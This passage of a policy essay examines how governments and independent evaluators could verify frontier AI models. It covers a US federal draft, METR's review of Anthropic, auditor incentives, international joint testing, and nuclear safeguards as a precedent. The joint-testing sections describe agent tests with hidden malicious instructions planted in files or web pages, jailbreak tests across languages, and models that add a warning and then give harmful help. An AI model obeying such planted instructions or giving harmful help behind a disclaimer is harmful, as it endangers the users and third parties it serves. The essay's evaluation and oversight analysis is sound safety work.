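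Under the draft's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight or escaping control. Two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk. The definition also leaves out risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, though foreign governments might be especially interested in those risks.

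CAISI's director would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The director would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. The last condition would give a verifier a reason to be strict, since one bad approval could end its business.

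A developer would have to undergo verification if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It must give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The verifier reports to CAISI's director twice a year, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier finding.

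These powers of access are much stronger than those CAISI or the British institute has now, but a bad result has weaker consequences than refusing access. A developer that refuses access or misleads the government about an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, and another section punishes developers that break their own published safety frameworks. But if a verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer need only report what it has done in response, "if any". The section on verification contains no fine for doing nothing. An attorney general could ask a court to enforce compliance, which would take time.

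The federal draft provides that the developer "shall retain" a licensed verifier, which ordinarily means that the developer picks and pays the verifier. Fathom criticises OpenAI's rival proposal for letting developers retain their own auditor, yet the draft uses the same verb. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the draft limits the choice to licensed organisations, and CAISI could narrow it further through its conflict-of-interest rules.

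In the voluntary version that Fathom favours for ordinary harms to people and property, a developer would gain a mark that customers trust, clearer legal standing and easier access to insurance. Under the federal draft, where developers have no choice, they would mainly avoid fines. The draft gives legal protection to verifiers rather than developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only in an American federal court, and only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. Few organisations would take on the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but this protection would leave a Kenyan victim of a careless audit with no claim under American law.

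The main American proposals differ most on who chooses the tester and who can stop a model. The table adapts Fathom's comparison and adds the accord.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the evaluator | Who outside the company can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | The developer | Nobody |
| Federal draft | CAISI, within the draft's definition | The developer, from licensed organisations | A court, at an attorney general's request |
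| Anthropic's framework | CAISI | Open, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator | The government |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, for audit methods only | The developer | Nobody; the government advises |

State laws have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026, and in May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check products against them. Neither requires a frontier developer to submit a model. The federal draft's sections on transparency and verification would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due at the end of the first year, so Congress would have about two years of results when it decided.

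A licence from CAISI would help a foreign regulator tell a serious laboratory from a weak one, but it would also put the private verifier under the director of an American agency, who could revoke the licence. The reports go to that director and are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. State attorneys general can opt in to receive them, but the verification section gives foreign regulators no such right.

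### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what a private evaluator can learn without a licence or legal powers. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question nobody can answer by testing a finished model from outside. The answer matters for every other check, because test results go out of date sooner if models improve faster.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

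METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, that score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

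METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company's public risk report said the acceleration from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy between the two versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

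However, readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind the main estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would say the same. No neutral party ruled on which redactions were justified.

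METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection is modest, but it gives a foreign official more than CAISI currently does, because the official can see where the gaps are and decide how far to trust METR's judgment about the withheld evidence.

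News of the findings spread without most of these qualifications. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), described development as about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines, and that a naive extrapolation put AI capable of fully improving itself less than a year away. In effect, many readers accepted a private body's finding because of its reputation, without repeating the check.

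That reputation has some basis. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of the company's staff. Anthropic still gave METR access again in August. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced "employee-like access" for METR, along with work by SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. So at least one developer has tolerated a critical evaluator, but one case is weak evidence of what a company would do if a finding threatened a launch worth billions of dollars.

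In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than most auditors do. The operational part is harder for any evaluator to meet. Even one that takes no money from a developer needs access to the developer's frontier models, and the developer decides who gets it.

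The work also took a lot of staff time. Two and a half people spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, which comes to about six months of one person's time. Under the federal draft, every large developer would undergo a full audit twice a year.

### When the checked party pays the checker

Most auditors are paid by the organisations they audit, so an auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid reporting bad news. The best evidence on how serious this problem is, and on what can fix it, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

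Plants there with high pollution potential needed a yearly environmental audit from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants and picked 233 of them at random for a new system, while the rest kept the old one. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

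- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were drawn at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover honest work.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the same smokestacks again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

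Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest people. But the researchers tested the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

AI developers differ from Gujarati factories in several ways. A second person can repeat a smokestack reading the next day, and the regulator could close a plant that exceeded the limit. Frontier evaluators may also care more about their reputations than auditors in a crowded, low-priced market. Still, there is little reason to assume that having developers pay their evaluators is harmless, when having factories pay their auditors did so much harm even though anyone with the right instrument could catch a false report.

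### Which of the reforms could cross a border

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy, because money moves across borders more easily than model weights do. Developers would pay in according to their revenue or computing power, and the fund would hire the evaluators. Anthropic already proposes pooled funding in its framework. The accord's six signatories could set up such a fund by contract, without waiting for a treaty, and companies elsewhere could join. The companies should not run the fund, though, because they would then still be paying their own evaluators, but collectively instead of individually. The fund would be more convincing if insurers, large customers and the states where the systems are used held most of the seats on its board.

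Drawing evaluators at random is harder, because somebody must have the power to make a developer accept whoever is drawn. CAISI could perhaps do this within the United States under the federal draft. Among authorities dealing with foreign developers, the European Commission comes closest to having that power, and it could draw the independent experts it appoints under the AI Act by lot from an approved list. Random selection would make little difference, though, if only two or three organisations in the world could do the test, because each developer would soon get the same evaluators again.

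A second team can repeat a check only if it has the same version of the model and the same test conditions. Fathom cites OpenAI's advice that a model's performance depends on its "harness", meaning the tools, memory and budget the evaluator gives it. Two honest teams with different harnesses could therefore get different results. The British institute has the staff to repeat a sample of private tests, but it would need permission from developers and the US government. The federal draft would let CAISI order a new audit to reproduce an earlier one, but the developer would again be the one to obtain it. An international programme of repeat checks could start with open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission.

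Paying evaluators for accuracy would have to wait until there was a reliable way to check their answers. In Gujarat, a second measurement of the same chimney showed who had been accurate. A funder could do something similar for a narrow, repeatable task, such as building an attack from a known software flaw. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and nobody has a better instrument to show which figure is right. Paying bonuses to evaluators whose answers agreed would mostly teach them to copy each other.

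## Can governments accept each other's test results?

Most countries lack the staff and access to repeat tests of frontier AI models, so they will have to rely on somebody else's results. Mutual recognition, an agreement between states to accept each other's test results or certificates, would let them do this without a final verifier. Each state keeps its own tester, and the states agree in advance which results they will accept from each other and for what purpose. For example, Kenya might accept British findings on a model's hacking ability but run its own tests of the model's Swahili.

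### How recognition works for a radio

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a radio in Germany. European law limits how much the radio may interfere with other equipment, and somebody has to measure the interference. A laboratory in Osaka can do it because of four arrangements:

1. A standard describes how to make the measurement, down to the position of the antenna.
2. An accreditation body has examined the laboratory and found it competent to make that measurement.
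3. Accreditation bodies from other countries have examined the Japanese one. Bodies that pass this peer review treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.
4. The EU and Japan have a treaty under which the EU accepts certificates from bodies that Japan designates.

German officials don't have to inspect the radio before it goes on sale, but they can still take it off the market if it interferes with other equipment. Kuch and Kirmes explain that World Trade Organization rules encourage this use of accreditation so that safety requirements don't become trade barriers and companies don't pay for the same test in every country.

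The Osaka laboratory applies the European limit, and Japan can keep a different one at home. A similar arrangement would be useful for AI because governments that disagree about how much risk to tolerate could still share measurements. If the British institute reported that a model had completed 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, Kenya could use that result to refuse the model even if Britain allowed it.

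### What AI lacks

Frontier models have no equivalent of the radio standard. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that laboratories may need reference datasets as well as agreed measures. Unlike a reference weight, whose mass can be public, a reference set of bioweapons questions would stop working once developers had trained on it. Laboratories in several countries would therefore have to share it while keeping it secret.

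The lack of a standard also holds back accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit AI evaluators, but accrediting private firms would not be enough for mutual recognition. For Japan to rely on CAISI or the British institute, someone outside those institutes has to examine them too.

Accreditors already review each other's work, and this peer review could extend to AI once they had AI work to review. Governments could also agree by treaty to accept each other's test results. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU. But that provision covers products such as medical software or hiring tools, and the Act has no similar route for accepting a foreign government's tests of a frontier model.

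### The international network

Governments compare their testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The US Commerce and State Departments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety*. It still has its original ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where the strongest open-weight models are developed, is not a member.

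The network's members dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes this as a renewed focus on measurement. The network works on methods but does not certify models, and membership does not oblige a government to accept another member's findings.

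Its first guidance document came out in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British AI Security Institute, says that the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability (elicitation) and log what happened. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. When NIST asked for comments on the draft, it wrote that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

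The members have agreed on some principles, such as stating the purpose of a test and reporting uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how much to disclose as an open question. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. Withholding them is sensible, but they are what a foreign government would most want to see before relying on a finding about weapons or hacking.

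It is also unclear how much the United States wants from the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, along with good measurement science. Other members presumably promote their own interests too. But a shared test method is most useful to them if the United States, which has the most frontier developers, uses it and publishes the results.

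### Three institutes test the same model

The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to find out why competent testers get different answers. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One benchmark consisted of school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text could not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

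| Institute | Maths, percent correct | Reading, F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths scores at first differed by more than 5 points, even though all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. An outsider with only the scores could not have found the cause, but the teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. After they fixed this, the gap shrank to less than 2 points.

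The reading scores differed by almost 10 points because the American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake. A government needs the higher score if it is worried about what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but it may learn more from the lower score if it is buying the model for its clerks.

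The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. An English result would therefore have been a poor guide for Kenya, where many people speak Swahili.

### When a warning counts as a refusal

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in other languages. Singapore ran the tests on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model judged each answer, and then people from the participating institutes judged the answers in languages they knew.

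*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 percent. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. The disagreements most often involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one test, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer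 rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

Human reviewers were also an imperfect reference, since some changed their minds when they reread a prompt. The Canadian reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts meant to test for misuse no longer made sense. Debugging cannot remove this kind of disagreement, because the testers are applying different rules.

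The exercise also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time the institutes agreed on the model's instructions before they started, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a model is safe to release.

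### Agents are harder to judge

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction.

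*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models behaved safely in about 46 percent and 23 percent of tasks on average. These figures are hard to interpret because agents also failed if they could not complete a harmless task. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The Canadian reviewers expect that protection to disappear as the models' Farsi improves.

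UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that two AI judges disagreed with people in about 23 percent and 28 percent of cases, and that the judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people counted it as a failure and some judges did not. The judges date from 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra still missed violations in UK AISI's recent test. People also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

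The other half of the exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The testers changed the instructions, took away tools and doubled the amount of text the agents could produce. Most of these changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. This suggests that two laboratories running the same hacking tasks would not have to match every setting, which would make it easier for governments to accept each other's results.

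They would have to repeat each task, though, because on about half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The testers also had to check the test environment. Seah and colleagues found signs that it was faulty in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

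The exercises are good evidence that government testers can find out why their results disagree if they share the model, tasks, code and logs. They are much weaker evidence that testers could do this for an unreleased model that one government has examined in a classified setting and the others have never seen.

### Security certificates with a ceiling

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1990s with firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Several countries had their own security tests, and a manufacturer might have to pass more than one. The governments merged the tests into a single standard, the Common Criteria, and in 1998 five of them agreed to recognise each other's certificates. About thirty countries now belong to the agreement, though China does not.

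An approved laboratory examines the product. A national certification body, often part of the country's cybersecurity or intelligence agency, then checks the laboratory's work and signs the certificate. Experts from other member countries periodically review that body. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country without a laboratory can join. Kenya would need the same option in an arrangement for AI.

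The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At level 2, the laboratory tests the product using an outline of its design. At level 4, it also examines source code, and at level 7 it expects a formal mathematical treatment of the design.

Members used to accept each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the ceiling to level 2 for most products. Deeper examinations were slow and expensive, and their results depended too much on who did them. Members now accept higher levels only for types of product for which they have jointly written a detailed specification, including the tests that a laboratory must run. They may also refuse a foreign certificate if the product will protect classified information.

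A group of European states accepts each other's deeper examinations, up to level 7 for smart cards and some similar devices. The laboratories, certifiers and manufacturers of these products meet in a closed working group to compare new attacks and agree on how to score the difficulty of each. Acceptance at this level depended on a small number of states, a narrow class of products and years of sharing secrets.

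An agreement on frontier models would probably face the same limit. Governments could accept each other's scores on a fixed set of hacking tasks fairly soon. The results of a month of attacks on a model's safeguards would be harder to accept, because they depend on the attackers' skill and the report may be too sensitive to share. But a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs those results more than the scores. The European smart-card group is the more useful precedent for that purpose, but it would be hard to copy with ten members, one of which says it is there to advance its own interests.

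### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation relies more heavily on recognition. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies the design, and other countries normally accept that certificate after a limited review of their own. The UN's aviation agency audits how well countries oversee aviation, but it doesn't re-examine each aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month.

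The FAA had left much of the work to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An Indonesian airline therefore relied on its own regulator, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing.

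A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and before any other national authority. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. EASA grounded it on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. China's decision was correct, but a sceptic could easily have dismissed it as politics because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner.

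EASA then stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft and insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed flight controls and crew procedures well beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots on test flights. It cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and added conditions, including a procedure that let crews silence a false stall alarm by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's instructions did not allow. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023.

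Accepting other regulators' certificates has worked well in aviation for decades, and one failure does not show that every country should certify every aircraft. But the regulators that accepted the FAA's certificate did not know how much of the evidence came from Boeing. They could recover because each still had the legal power to ground the aircraft and EASA, unlike most aviation authorities, had enough engineers to redo the work.

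AI makes it even easier to mistake a developer's evidence for a government's. A government testing institute that has a few weeks before a launch may run some tests itself and take the other results from the developer's report. If it publishes a single favourable summary, a foreign reader cannot tell which results came from the institute's own tests.

### When relying on another government is reasonable

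A government can reasonably rely on another's measurement if several institutes have already run the same test on a shared model and got similar results. Governments could make the joint exercises a regular requirement for accepting each other's results. Before Japan accepted British scores for models' hacking ability, for instance, both countries' institutes would test the same open-weight model without seeing each other's results, then explain any gap. They would need to repeat this whenever the test changed substantially. An accepted score should apply only to the version of the model that the institute tested.

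The report should also state who produced each piece of evidence, how much access the testers had and how long they worked. This information would have helped EASA in 2017. A government that cannot publish the details could let a few cleared specialists from the relying country read them. If it refuses, the relying country may still choose to trust that government, but it should not describe the result as verified.

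A government that relies on another country's tests needs to keep some capacity of its own. If Kenya accepts a British test, for example, it needs a few people who can read the logs and ask why the testers stopped after ten attempts, though it doesn't need to be able to repeat the test. It also needs the legal power to suspend a service without waiting for Britain.

Governments should accept a foreign warning about an AI system more readily than a foreign finding that the system is safe. Wrongly accepting a warning leaves citizens without a product for a few weeks, but wrongly accepting a safety finding could expose them to danger. Because a state could use false warnings against a rival's companies, any suspension of the product should end unless the state that issued the warning supplies its evidence within a fixed time.

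A small agreement along these lines is possible now. Four members of the network, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed a promise to develop a common evaluation framework and publish comparable findings in November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They could start with hacking tests of open-weight models.

### When two testers disagree

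Suppose American testers find that a model cannot build a working attack on a hospital network, and Irish testers find that it can. The two teams should first confirm that they tested the same version, and then exchange logs. A wrong file name or a limit on answer length may explain the difference, as similar faults did in the joint exercises.

If both tests worked properly, the Irish finding that the system has the ability should normally prevail, because the American testers may have failed to draw it out. Likewise, when testing safeguards, one jailbreak that works outweighs a thousand hours in which other people failed to find one. Governments could write this rule into a recognition agreement, which would settle many disputes without a court or a superior laboratory.

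The rule doesn't help if the testers agree on what the model did but disagree about whether it was acceptable. In that case, they should publish the measurement they agree on and let each country apply its own limit. The rule also doesn't help if one tester refuses to show its evidence. The other members could stop recognising that tester's results, but they cannot force it to share the evidence.

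Each government would then decide for itself, and a model might be legal in one country and suspended in the next. Countries tolerated such a split in aviation for almost two years, when the 737 MAX carried passengers in the United States and Europe but not in China. They could also tolerate one over a closed model, because a government can order the service blocked on its territory. But no government can recall open weights, so the most permissive country effectively decides for everyone.

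## Could an international inspectorate like the nuclear one check AI developers?

An international inspectorate would send its own staff into data centres and developers' offices, so governments would have less need to trust one another's tests. Supporters usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency is a compromise. The United States proposed a much more powerful body eleven years before the IAEA opened, and some of the reasons that plan failed would also apply to AI.

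### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though two of its senior science officials had warned that others could catch up within four years. A State Department committee asked a group of consultants, led by the administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to control the technology. The consultants reported that a ban relying only on inspection and policing offered "no prospect for security against atomic warfare", as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended.

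The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. This would make the inspectors' work much easier, because anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The authority would also do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants feared it would otherwise know too little to recognise new threats.

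President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter version to the UN on 14 June 1946, with certain punishment for violators and no Security Council veto to protect them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that the order of the steps also favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could withdraw before then. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, discuss enforcement afterwards, and keep the veto.

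Neither side changed its position, and when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 31 December, ten countries supported the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

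Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was set on having a bomb, and American officials wanted theirs as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Whoever was in charge, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. The two delegations argued at length about the veto, which critics at the time considered almost irrelevant, since if a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with or without a veto.

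Talks about AI would raise the same question of who goes first, because each government would want to see the other's secrets before showing its own. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn how the leading models work, and American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might learn how many chips had got past export controls.

### How the IAEA checks a state

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, is the best test of that idea. It owns no mines or power stations. It checks what states tell it about theirs, through a system called safeguards:

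1. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges each member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use.
2. The state declares what material it has and where, and submits the designs of its facilities. It collects this information from the operators.
3. The agency checks whether the reported amounts add up.
4. Inspectors visit to count and measure the material, take samples, and examine the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
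5. About once a year, analysts compare the state's reports, the inspectors' results and outside information such as satellite images, and draw a conclusion about the state.
6. If the state has broken its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting in the third step works like a bank statement. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89, a kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in a pipe, or the difference may be within the instruments' margin of error.

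The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency tries to detect a loss within a month. This is difficult at very large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the agency relies more on cameras and seals there.

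All this costs less than one might expect. The agency's regular budget has recently been a little over €400 million a year, and safeguards take somewhat more than a third of it. The IAEA (2015) counted about 850 staff in its safeguards department that year. In 2024, according to the IAEA, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 places in 190 states.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies its strictest checks only to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain signed voluntary agreements instead, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that the agency does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. The agency draws conclusions only about the facilities selected for checks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because the United States and China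 are the two most important countries for frontier AI. An AI inspectorate with the same arrangement would examine data centres thoroughly in a country like Kenya, but could visit American and Chinese ones only with those governments' agreement.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

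The inspectors had checked declared material, as their rules required. The IAEA later acknowledged that effective inspection also meant looking for undeclared material and activities. In 1997 its Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states may sign. States that sign it must report on every part of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

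Such traces are hard to remove. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the mix of isotopes in the inspectors' samples pointed to several times. The agency had caught a false declaration, but it could do little when North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

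### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed for years to explain signs of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors have not seen the bombed plants since.

The accounting had worked well until then. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, on the day of the first attack. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock amounts to a little over ten "significant quantities", the agency's unit for roughly how much material could make one bomb. The report adds that the agency can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts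 of Iran's enriched uranium.

The IAEA could still watch from outside. Its analysts saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. They asked to go in, and Iran refused. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported on 19 November 2026 that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

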